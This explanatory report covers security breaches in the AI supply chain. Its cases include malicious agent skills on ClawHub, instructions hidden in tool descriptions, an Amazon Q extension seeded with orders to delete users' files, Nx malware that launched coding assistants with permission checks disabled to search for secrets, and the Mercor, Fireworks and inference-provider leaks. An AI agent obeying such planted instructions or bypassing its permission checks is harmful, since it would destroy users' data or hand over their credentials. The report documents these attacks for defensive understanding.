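Neither study identifies an organisation that lost anything this way. A coding agent that searches the registry before suggesting a package should invent fewer names. But if it also installs packages by itself, nobody may notice a strange name.

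### Skills, tool servers and instruction files

Attackers have had more visible success with skills, the add-ons that tell an AI agent how to do a task. In early 2026 the security company Koi disclosed the ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for the OpenClaw agent. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill took only a text file and an account more than a week old. The malicious skills stole keys to AI models, SSH keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers inflated download counts and ratings so their skills ranked above genuine ones.

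*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86% told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting a harmless-looking task. The skill's text persuades them to install malware, much as a fake download page would. The study describes most of the sample as ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new setting.

The size of the campaign depends on who counted, when and how:

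| Malicious skills | How they were counted |
|---|---|
| 341 of 2,857 | Koi's first audit |
| 824 or more | A later count, after the marketplace had grown |
| At least 1,184 | Skills traced to twelve accounts by 5 February |
| 76 | Skills that researchers confirmed by hand in a separate study |

*ASTELD* (2026) credits the count of 824 to Bitdefender, while *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) credits it to Koi. The sources also disagree about whether the busiest account published 354 or 677 of the skills. The lowest figure comes from *Technical Report* (2026), whose researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. They also counted copies of the same skill separately, so even a careful count of uploads may exceed the number of different attacks. None of these figures shows how many people installed a malicious skill.

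A tool server gives an agent access to another program or service, often through the Model Context Protocol. The model reads a description of each tool to decide when to use it, so an attacker can hide instructions in the description, such as an order to send private data elsewhere. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists this among "production incidents" but describes only what a malicious server could do and names no victim. At least one real server has been malicious, though it used ordinary code rather than hidden instructions. In September 2025, Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a package for sending email, had started secretly copying its users' messages to an outside address.

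Developers also steer coding assistants with instruction files, which they store with a project's code. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) studied 6,145 of these files from public GitHub repositories and found that 10.1% were exact copies of files in unrelated projects. In about three-quarters of the matching pairs, the two files belonged to different organisations. The paper does not report attacks, but a malicious instruction could spread the same way, and developers would have no record of where it came from.

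### Amazon Q, Nx and later cases

In July 2025 an outsider got a malicious change into the public code of Amazon Q's extension for VS Code, and Amazon shipped it in version 1.84.0. The change contained instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The extension had nearly a million installations. Amazon traced the attack to a GitHub token in its build system that had too many permissions. The company said a syntax error had stopped the planted code from running and no customer resources were affected.

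The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the code was deliberately defective and meant as a warning. This can't be verified. Either way, Amazon didn't catch the code before release, and customers were safe because the attack didn't work. In a similar, more recent case, Cursor served its users a tampered Claude Code extension, which a later section covers.

A more damaging attack came a month later through Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects. On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious Nx releases on npm, using a token they had stolen through a flaw in the project's pipeline. Besides stealing credentials in the usual way, the malware looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with permission checks turned off and prompted it in plain English to search the computer for files that might contain secrets. It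 then posted the stolen data in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

An assistant is useful to a thief because it may recognise valuable files that a fixed list of file names would miss. A scanner that looks for suspicious code may also miss a request written in English. But some of the assistants refused such requests, and the malware could steal the most dangerous credentials without an assistant's help.

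Wiz reported that attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public. Google later described an intruder who started with a credential stolen in the Nx attack and took over an unnamed company's cloud systems within 72 hours. The coding assistants probably contributed little to this harm.

Later attackers have tried other ways to use assistants. Mini Shai-Hulud installed itself in Claude Code, and the other three models that Düzgün found in November targeted coding agents directly. According to ThreatRoundup, if a user typed "What is", the models output instructions for any agent that could run commands, directing it to download and run a script. People had downloaded these three models 482 times, but the attack would work only if an agent obeyed, and nobody has reported how often that happened.

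## What is exposed when a data contractor is breached?

A data contractor holds private information about the people it recruits and confidential information about the AI developers that use their work, so one breach can harm both. The best-documented case is the March 2026 breach of Mercor, which began with the LiteLLM attack. Mercor has confirmed that an intruder downloaded some workers' personal information. It is much less clear what the intruder learned about how Mercor's clients train their models.

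### What data contractors do and hold

Models learn partly from examples and judgements that people produce. A data contractor recruits those people, checks their identity and skills, and pays them. A lawyer might write a hard question about contract law, with an ideal answer. A nurse might compare two chatbot answers and say which is safer, or write rules for grading hundreds of similar answers.

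Scale AI, another data contractor, gradually brought in better-paid people with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced qualifications to help develop more sophisticated models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Mercor started by using AI to recruit tech employees, then moved into finding experts for AI developers. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026).

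Mercor says it has nearly five million experts. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) puts its payouts at a little over $2 million a day, or about 40 cents per expert, so most of them can't be working on any given day. A contractor like this holds data about many people to whom it pays little or nothing.

That data can be very personal. Mercor uses AI to interview applicants and keeps recordings of at least some interviews. Workers who have sued the company say it also held background checks, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers.

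A breach can also expose clients' confidential material. According to *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, a note by the investment research firm Sacra, AI developers give contractors unreleased model outputs, safety data, grading rules and product roadmaps. A contractor may also keep copies of the finished datasets, including the questions, answers and grades its workers produced.

How much data a contractor stores depends on who runs the software its workers use. If the workers log in to the client's system, the contractor may hold little more than the workers' personal records. If they use the contractor's system, the contractor also holds the tasks and the results.

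### What task instructions reveal

Suppose a developer wants its model to give better medical advice. The developer asks doctors to write questions in which the patient leaves out an important fact. The grading rules add points if an answer asks for the missing fact and subtract points if it sends the patient to hospital unnecessarily.

Anyone who reads these instructions learns that the current model probably handles such questions badly, what the developer would like it to do instead, and how the developer scores its answers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the grading rules largely determine what the model learns. A rival could use the same rules to train its own model.

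The accompanying paperwork can also reveal the developer's plans. An order for 50,000 medical questions and 500 legal ones suggests where the developer is spending its money, and a deadline may indicate when it plans to train its next model.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says the Mercor breach may have exposed how developers choose data, how they have people label it, and their wider training strategies. It argues that rivals can copy a dataset more easily than a method. But a contractor normally sees only part of the method. It doesn't need to know the model's design, how the developer mixes the contractor's data with other data, or the settings of the training run.

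### The Mercor breach

The poisoned LiteLLM releases appeared on 24 March 2026. According to the *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that Mercor sent to affected workers, the malware gave an intruder access to some of its systems from that day until 30 March. The releases were already in quarantine for most of that time, so the intruder was presumably using stolen credentials or a backdoor, though Mercor hasn't said which. Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly, but by its own dates the intruder had access for six days.

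The notice calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which describes Trivy better. This is probably a drafting mistake, because the intruder's access began on the day of the LiteLLM releases and Mercor blames LiteLLM in all its public statements.

Mercor confirmed the incident on 31 March, and SANS Internet Storm Center counts the company as the first to publicly acknowledge being hit by the campaign. By then the extortion group Lapsus$ had claimed on its website to have Mercor's data. Mercor's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the incident was connected to that claim or whether anyone had taken data, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*.

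Mercor emailed its workers about the incident in early April, but did not tell those affected what they had lost until 25 and 26 June, almost three months after the intruder's access ended. In a public statement on 25 June, Mercor (2026) said that it had completed its investigation with two security firms, Latacora and Mandiant (Google's incident-response company).

The table separates what Mercor has confirmed from what Lapsus$ claimed:

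| | Mercor confirmed | Lapsus$ claimed | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Malware in LiteLLM | That it had Mercor's data | How Lapsus$ got any data |
| Amount | The intruder downloaded data | Up to four terabytes | The real size |
| Workers | Theft of sensitive information about a "very limited subset" | A user database, recorded interviews and identity documents | Which kinds of data each person lost |
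| Clients | A "very limited" effect on customer information | Source code, internal messages and support tickets | Whether these contained clients' instructions or datasets |

Lapsus$ and Mercor both have reasons to slant their accounts. Lapsus$ makes money by frightening victims and attracting buyers, while Mercor wants to keep its clients and has to defend itself against lawsuits.

### How many people, and how much data?

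The best available count of affected workers is 21,677, including 238 in Indiana. Both figures come from the State of Indiana's *DB Year to Date Report 7 2026* (2026), a list of data breaches that organisations have reported. The total is about 0.4% of Mercor's nearly five million experts, which is consistent with Mercor's "very limited subset". It is also about half the "more than 40,000" given in many news reports. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* traces that higher figure to a lawsuit filed on 1 April, long before Mercor had finished its investigation.

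The official count could still be too low. US breach laws generally require companies to notify people only about certain kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers, so the count might leave out someone whose only exposed data was a recorded interview.

Claims about the amount of data vary. Smalley reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that Lapsus$ claimed hundreds of gigabytes, while most other accounts give about four terabytes. The Next Web breaks the larger figure down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. It presents the total as Mercor's finding, but Mercor has not confirmed any of these figures.

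Four terabytes of data can be consistent with a count of 21,677 people because video takes up so much space. Nolan equates one terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so three terabytes would hold around 3,000 hours. If a typical interview lasts 20 minutes, that is only 9,000 interviews.

Clients can learn almost nothing about their own exposure from the size of the archive. A thousand pages of grading rules, stored as plain text, take up a few megabytes, so an archive a thousandth of the claimed four terabytes could hold every instruction that a client had ever sent. It is also possible for a four-terabyte archive to contain no client instructions.

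### Did the intruder get clients' training material?

Mercor says the effect on clients was limited because many of them have experts work on the clients' own platforms. This is plausible, and would have kept many tasks and finished datasets off Mercor's systems. But the explanation doesn't cover every client, and instructions can also reach a contractor through chat messages in which staff discuss projects, or support tickets in which workers raise problems with particular tasks. According to Nolan, the samples that Lapsus$ posted appeared to include both Slack messages and tickets.

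Screenshots of workers' computers could also expose a client's tasks, even when the client ran the platform itself. Some workers allege that Mercor took such screenshots. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims, and nobody has shown that the stolen data included screenshots.

The claim that attackers took clients' datasets and details of secret AI projects has weaker support than the claim about source code. Nolan attributes the first claim to unconfirmed reports online, and the breakdown of the four terabytes doesn't list client datasets separately.

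It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got any of Mercor's data. TeamPCP had reportedly begun working with Lapsus$ and may have passed on Mercor's credentials or the data itself. Lapsus$ is better known for tricking people into giving up their passwords and could have broken in separately. Mercor attributes the intruder's access to the malware, which makes a separate break-in less likely, but it doesn't name the intruder. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points to TeamPCP, even though the claims appeared under the Lapsus$ name.

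An intruder in a contractor's systems might also be able to change data. Altering a few grading rules could train the wrong behavior into a client's model, and the client might find the change harder to notice than a theft. There is no sign that this happened at Mercor, but the company's statements cover only what the intruder accessed and downloaded. To rule out tampering, a client would have to compare the data it received in late March with earlier batches.

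### How the clients responded

Meta reacted most strongly. WIRED reported in early April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and a Meta spokesman later confirmed the pause and an investigation, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026). Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has since ended the relationship after a security review, but it gives no date and doesn't quote Meta.

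This seems to conflict with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab, or Meta may have come back and then left again. Otherwise, one of the two accounts is wrong.

OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. It said the incident didn't affect its users' data, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. That is easy to believe, since a contractor that recruits experts has little need for ChatGPT users' conversations. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether its training data was exposed.

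Anthropic declined Bindley's request for comment. Some reports say it was investigating too, but it has taken no clear public position. Mercor says it gave each client findings specific to that client, so the developers may know much more than they have disclosed.

Mercor kept growing after the breach. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that its annualised gross revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion by the end of October. Investors also doubled their valuation of the company, to $20 billion. Clients may have stayed because they thought the leak was minor or because they needed the experts too much to leave, and the revenue figures don't show which.

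### The workers' lawsuits

Workers began suing the day after Mercor confirmed the breach. ComplianceHub.Wiki counts five proposed class actions filed in federal courts in California and Texas between 1 and 7 April, and Bindley reports at least seven by 22 April.

The suits make two kinds of allegation. The first is that Mercor failed to protect workers' data. The legal claims in one case include negligence, breach of an implied contract and violation of California's unfair competition law, according to SC Media.

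The second is that Mercor should never have collected or used some of the data. Bindley reports claims that the company monitored workers' computers and shared the results with clients, used recorded job interviews to train AI models, and shared background checks in violation of federal rules. Plaintiffs also say Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. If these claims are true, workers lost privacy before the breach. Mercor says it "strongly" disputes the "speculative claims".

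The lawsuits add little evidence about the breach itself. The law firm Hausfeld, which filed one of the suits on 21 April, says on its page *Mercor Data Breach* that several terabytes were stolen, but it relies on press reports and other court filings. Many of those press reports repeat what Lapsus$ said.

A trial might bring out more evidence, but there may never be one. ClaimsHero, which is recruiting workers to bring claims, says that Mercor's contract requires them to settle disputes through arbitration, a private process outside the courts, so it is organising many individual claims instead of a class action. ClaimsHero has a commercial interest in this approach, but Mercor has made a similar argument in court. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reported on 10 June that the company had asked a federal judge in Texas to send one worker's case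 to arbitration. That case concerns whether Mercor wrongly classified its workers, not the breach. The request is the most recent reported step in the litigation.

Most of the Mercor breach cases are in the Northern District of California. In January 2025, a judge there sent a suit over leaked data about 75,000 Tesla workers to arbitration because of the terms of their contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Breach Litigation Over Staff Data Leak Sent to Arbitration* (2025). If the Mercor cases go the same way, some workers may get compensation, but the public will probably learn little more about what the intruder took.

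Mercor has offered affected workers 24 months of free credit monitoring, and says it has no evidence that anyone has used their data for fraud. Credit monitoring can alert workers to a new loan in their name. It is much less useful if a criminal uses a recorded interview to imitate a worker's face and voice, which the worker cannot replace like a stolen password.

### How valuable are leaked training methods?

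A rival that obtained a developer's instructions and grading rules could skip some expensive trial and error. Developers can go through many failed attempts before they work out which tasks improve a model and how to score them without rewarding unwanted behavior. The final rules reflect what worked, and a rival could copy them at almost no cost.

A foreign state might gain more than a domestic competitor. An American company that trained on stolen grading rules would risk a lawsuit, and any employee who knew could report it. A developer protected by another government has less to fear from American courts. There is no public evidence that any developer, foreign or American, has used material stolen from Mercor.

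The main reason to doubt the value of leaked instructions to rivals is that they age quickly. Developers write many of them to fix weaknesses in their current model that the next one may not have. Once a product is on sale, rivals can also study its answers and learn a good deal about what its developer rewarded. A leak would then give them a head start of perhaps a few months, and only if they had the computing power and staff to use it.

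The instructions are also not very secret, because a developer has to show them to the people doing the work, who may number in the thousands and may soon work for a competitor. But each worker sees only a few tasks from one project, while an intruder could collect the instructions for many projects from several rival developers at once.

The developers' behaviour suggests that they take the risk seriously but don't treat it as decisive. Several moved work away from Scale AI in 2025 after Meta bought a large stake in it, partly because they didn't want a competitor to learn their plans. Yet they used Mercor even though their competitors did too, and most seem to have stayed after the breach.

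Part of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of material as if they were the same. A roadmap loses its value when the products come out, but a set of expert questions with reliable answers can stay useful for longer. A developer can train on it as long as its models still get many of the answers wrong, so material that is no longer useful to the leading developer may still help one a year behind.

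A breach can expose the test questions that developers keep secret so that they can measure a model on problems it has never seen. If these leak, the answers may end up in training data, and a high score is then weak evidence of the model's ability. The developer has to pay experts to write new questions, even if no rival ever sees the old ones. Leaked safety data could also do harm for as long as a model trained on it is in use, because instructions about what the model should refuse may help people find requests that the developer overlooked.

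The claim that the Mercor breach gave away the industry's training secrets depends on undisclosed facts, especially whether the stolen files included complete grading rules or datasets. If they did, the damage could be serious for several months, and longer for the test questions. The harm to workers is better established and may last longer too, because their faces and Social Security numbers, unlike training data, don't become outdated when new models are released.

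## What is exposed when a hosting or software vendor is breached?

A company that hosts models or stores keys for others holds its customers' data, and often credentials to systems the customers run themselves. When attackers breached the inference provider Fireworks AI in October 2026, they got both data and credentials. Uber lost driver's licence details, Notion lost chat transcripts, and the code editor Cursor ended up serving its users a tampered Claude Code extension.

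### Two breaches at Fireworks

Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Customers send prompts to the models it hosts and can also run evaluation jobs, which test how well a model does a task. These jobs may need to call the customer's other services, so customers can store the keys for those services with Fireworks.

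On 6 October, Fireworks found somebody misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the two bulletins that followed. In the first, Fireworks said the intruder had read settings used in evaluation jobs, including stored keys and tokens, in a limited number of accounts. It said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or live requests. On 9 November, after bringing in investigators from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, it said the intruder had also got account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. "No evidence" in an early bulletin often means only that the investigators haven't finished. A customer that relied only on the first bulletin would have thought until November that its datasets were safe.

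The second bulletin also disclosed another breach, this time at one of Fireworks' own vendors. On 23 October, attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used that access to run their own program on the machines, which exposed more customer data. Probably few of Fireworks' customers knew about this host.

Fireworks says it has found no effect on its inference service or its training toolkit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). The company blames a group that resells stolen model access, but nobody outside the investigation has confirmed this. It hasn't said how the attackers first got its credentials.

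### Uber's drivers and Notion's transcripts

Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to work in. According to David's summary of Uber's notice to the Iowa attorney general, attackers used Fireworks' valid credentials on 7 October to read driver's licence data there, and Uber's alerts did not go off. An alert designed to detect unfamiliar users is unlikely to be triggered by a login that Uber had approved.

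Fireworks found the misuse and started containing it on 6 October, a day before the attackers read Uber's data. It told Uber on 9 October, and Uber then cut its data connections. An immediate warning might have let Uber cut them in time, although Fireworks may not yet have known that the attackers could reach Uber.

The sources differ on whose system the attackers entered. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* describes it as Uber's account with Fireworks, while David describes an environment that Uber had built for its vendor. This matters because whoever runs a system normally keeps its logs and decides who can log in. David's version seems more likely, since it would explain why Uber had alerts that could have gone off.

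Notices in three states list about 7,870 affected people, and Uber has not given a total. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, rounds the total from these filings up to nearly 7,900. Both figures are minimums, and the real number could be much higher. Uber says it has found no misuse of the data so far and is offering drivers free credit monitoring.

Notion makes an app for documents and notes, with a built-in AI assistant. Fireworks notified Notion on 2 November, 27 days after finding the first intrusion, though the attackers may have taken Notion's data in the second one. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that they got chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular customer. Such transcripts are less useful to a thief, although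 they can still contain a client's name or a password, and Notion has more difficulty warning the right customers.

### From Cursor's coding traces to a tampered extension

Cursor used Fireworks for training and inference, and had given it a key to a storage bucket (a folder in cloud storage). The bucket held traces of Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025, which are records of what the agent did in a session, such as the files it read and the commands it ran.

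According to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), which draws on reporting by BleepingComputer, the attackers' key was read-only, so they could not change anything in the bucket. But some of the traces contained unredacted API credentials, which the attackers reportedly used to enter other Cursor systems and steal information from several software services. They also got a credential that let them publish to Cursor's extension marketplace, from which users download add-ons for the editor.

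The marketplace served the tampered extension for a little over 11 hours on 29 October, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. Anthropic did not make the altered version, and Cursor found no evidence of tampering with the official one. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. The English notice lists only release 2.1.313, but a Japanese version, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, also lists 2.1.312.

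The extension sent the attackers a description of the user's machine, including the names of its environment variables but not their values. It also added the attackers' key to the machine's authorized SSH keys and tried to open a connection through which they could log in. Cursor says this connection would nearly always have failed because the code had errors and needed administrator rights. Cursor still told affected users to replace their credentials, since a working backdoor could have let the attackers take more later. It also shut down and rebuilt the marketplace, and got the attackers' server taken offline.

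CyberSec24 also reports that, according to Cursor, the attackers in the first stage saw traces from fewer than 0.05% of users and got API credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01% of customers. These small shares understate the danger, because the attackers needed only a few working credentials to reach the marketplace. The people who installed the extension had chosen to trust Cursor and Anthropic, and most had probably never heard of Fireworks.

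Uber, Notion and Cursor all trace their incidents to Fireworks, and the dates fit. But as David points out, no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. Fireworks had two breaches, and more than one group could have used the same stolen credentials. Cursor's early notice didn't mention Fireworks.

### Two million prompts with bait inside

Uber and Notion learned of their losses because Fireworks noticed an intruder and told them. The security company Dragos tested what happens when a provider notices nothing. Its chief research officer published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

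Between July and November, the researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained two canary tokens, which are fake secrets that alert their owner when somebody uses them. One was a web link that appeared nowhere else, and the other was a set of Amazon cloud keys for an empty account. If anybody opened the link or tried the keys, the researchers could look up which prompt had contained them, where that prompt had been sent, and its privacy settings.

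Researchers found that attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, the earliest in mid-July. None of the three knew until the researchers told them. Dragos has not named the providers. Some of the stolen requests had a zero-data-retention setting, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing the prompt or the answer.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach. In late October the researchers sent a couple of hundred Amazon keys to one provider during a few short windows, each key in a single request. The attacker captured all of these requests, including some that the provider had rejected before they reached a model, so the attacker must have been copying traffic near where it arrived. In some cases the attacker tried the keys within hours, then looked for stored files and passwords,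 and tried to create new users and keys for running models on Amazon's service.

One attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers at once, because a single rented server used secrets from both. On 1 November the attacker started using ARTEX, an AI-driven security-testing tool, but only to check that keys it already had still worked.

Prompts can also be exposed without a break-in. On an inference marketplace, anyone with suitable hardware can offer to run a model, and requests go to the cheapest seller. Some sellers listed models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and read the requests they received. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand.

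Customers could end up using these sellers without choosing them. One of the keys the seller in France tried had gone through a different routing service, which was quietly passing some of its traffic to the marketplace. That service has since told Dragos it has stopped doing this. The researchers traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they could not identify. They also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens (pieces of text) to every prompt. Dragos has not named the marketplace.

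### The lab that opened the links

The researchers also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models between July and October. These included about two-thirds of the requests marked for zero data retention or no data collection, so the settings seem to have made little difference. The same thing happened with prompts sent to American hosting companies that resell the lab's models, even though a customer might have picked an American host to keep its prompts away from the lab.

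The original study did not name the lab. Dragos has since identified MiniMax as the lab that exposed users' data even when they had opted out of storage, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises the explanation MiniMax published on 24 November: a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. It found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached outsiders, apart from the opening of the links.

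This could well explain most of the link-opening, since security products often visit links to see whether they are malicious. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many inference providers, told users that somebody had opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after the prompts. That timing fits the explanation less well, because a check two to five days later can't protect the person who sent the link, though it might still help a company build a list of bad sites.

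The explanation is harder to reconcile with another finding. A program for copying code repositories, running on a different cloud, tried to copy private repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only for prompts sent to that lab's models. A monitor that checks web links would not normally try to download source code.

Twenty-four days after one test prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have found the rest in a stored copy. The Hacker News takes this to have been a copy of the full prompt, but a copy of the link would have been enough, and MiniMax admits to storing links. If the chat was at MiniMax, staff may have been looking into the complaint. Outsiders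 will find it hard to settle the question because MiniMax has deleted the links from its logs.

As a precaution, Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers who had used three of them to treat any secret in their prompts as exposed.

### How strong is the evidence?

When somebody tries a key that the researchers sent in only one request to one company, the request almost certainly leaked. The key is practically impossible to guess, and nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to the empty account. An automatic scanner might test whether a key works, but it would have no reason to create new users with it.

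An opened link is weaker evidence, because a model with a search tool or a security filter may visit an address simply because it appears in the prompt. The researchers found one large American provider still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. This shows that the provider kept the link, but not that a person read the prompt or that the company trained a model on it.

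The method is also better at showing that a request leaked than where it leaked. A request may pass through an aggregator, a reseller and a rented server before it reaches the model, and any of them can copy it. The researchers could narrow down the source by sending requests along different routes and comparing which ones leaked. The rejected requests in the largest breach also helped narrow it down, because they never reached the model.

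A provider may have been breached even if no one used the planted cloud keys. A thief who collects prompts for their business secrets may ignore the keys, and a careful one may suspect that they are bait. The count of three breached providers is therefore a minimum, and a breach rate can't be calculated without knowing how many providers the researchers tested and how thoroughly.

The researchers can't count the real victims because they saw thefts only of their own prompts. Dragos says that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers handled both together. That inference is reasonable, especially for the breach in which the attacker took every test request during the windows. But nobody has published the number of customers affected or shown that an attacker used a real customer's secret.

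### What OpenRouter did

On 22 November OpenRouter said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, notified all potentially affected customers, and withdrawn its zero-data-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's service for one model. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

OpenRouter has not named the three providers it removed, so they may not be the three that Dragos found had been breached. OpenRouter withdrew some of the 125 endpoints only as a precaution, so 125 is not the number of proven leaks.

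Three providers, Novita, Phala and Together, had published notices by then. Together's notice covers prompts that leaked in June and July, so at least some of that leakage began before Dragos sent its first test prompt. OpenRouter says other affected providers have not posted anything publicly.

OpenRouter is adapting the canary method to run the tests continuously. It is also checking network routes for providers that forward requests to third parties, and says an endpoint will need "appropriate assurances and validation" to get the label back. The first two measures are probably more useful. Some endpoints had the label even though their providers broke their promises, so more assurances would add little without testing.

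### Customer lists and stored keys

Vendors that never run a model can also expose the data of an AI company or its customers. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, on platform.openai.com, the website where developers manage their access to its models. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had exported a dataset from its systems. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data 16 days later. The dataset contained profile information about users of the site. The breach also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, such as people who had submitted help centre tickets. According to OpenAI, the attacker did not get chats, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details, and did not enter OpenAI's own systems.

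The main danger from a list like this is probably fraud. A criminal who knows that someone has an OpenAI developer account can send a convincing fake warning about the account and ask for the password.

The OpenCode breach of October 2026 was more immediately useful to a thief. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent, and its Console service holds a team's keys for model providers, much as a gateway does. On 17 October OpenCode confirmed that an intruder had entered the service the night before. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, quotes the company's email to customers, which says the intruder accessed "a legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning". Keys for outside providers may have been exposed, and any that still work are as useful to a thief as keys from the replacement system.

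OpenCode said the incident affected 1.4% of Console's users, all of whom had linked an outside provider. The number of people affected can't be calculated from OpenCode's claimed 13 million monthly users, because most of them may never have used Console. The company also said the breach was related to "a large-scale distillation attack", but has not published evidence for this. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which takes a great many requests, and an attacker with stolen keys could bill those requests to the keys' owners. As with LiteLLM, there is no sign that the intruder entered the model providers' own systems.

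The same kind of breach had happened in May at Braintrust, whose tools test and monitor AI applications. SecurityWeek reports that attackers entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts and probably got keys that customers used to access models. By early November, three more software companies, WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, had disclosed hacks. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) connects these hacks with a wave of attacks in which hackers stole AI access tokens for LLMjacking and used AI-assisted tools to work faster.

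A report about Anthropic has much weaker support. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes AI agents that reportedly reached the company's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. Neither Anthropic nor whoever ran the agents seems to have published a first-hand account. The story is plausible, given how many companies were breached through vendors that autumn, but it should be treated as unconfirmed. "Business systems" could mean anything from calendars to contracts, and access to them is not evidence that anyone reached Anthropic's models or its customers' prompts.

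### Why zero data retention and security certificates are not enough

A zero-data-retention promise is about one thing, the storage of prompts and answers. Most of the losses described above involved something else, or happened before a provider would have deleted anything:

| What leaked | Would keeping a zero-data-retention promise have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Uber's driver's licence data | No, because it was in cloud storage that Fireworks could read |
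| Cursor's coding traces | No, because they were in a storage bucket to which Fireworks had a key |
| Notion's chat transcripts | Possibly, depending on why Fireworks had them |
| Prompts at the three breached providers | Not those that the attacker copied on arrival |
| Prompts read by marketplace sellers | Yes, if the sellers had made such a promise and kept it |
| Links in MiniMax's security logs | Yes |
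| Keys in OpenCode's Console | No, because the service has to store keys to work |

Even a provider that stores nothing has to read a prompt to answer it. An attacker already on the provider's machines can copy the prompt at that moment, and Moore points out that a privacy flag doesn't prevent this.

The promise also binds only the company that makes it. A customer may have an agreement with an aggregator, which sends the request to a reseller, which sends it to the lab that made the model. All three can see the full prompt and answer. Sending requests directly to the company that runs the model removes some of these steps. Dragos considers this the smallest exposure short of running a model oneself, although the provider can still be breached.

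Zero data retention is still worth having because it limits how far back an attacker can read. Someone who gets into a provider for an hour can copy an hour's prompts if the provider keeps nothing, but perhaps a year's if it keeps everything. Cursor's traces were mostly from 2025. Deleting them sooner, or at least removing the credentials they contained, could have stopped the attack before it reached the marketplace.

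The security certificate that American software companies most often show customers is SOC 2, which is strictly speaking an auditor's report. The auditor examines whether the security controls on the systems the company has included meet a set of criteria. A good report is some evidence that the vendor checks who has access to its systems and removes access for people who leave. But it covers a past period and may not include research machines rented from another company, like the ones attackers reached at Fireworks.

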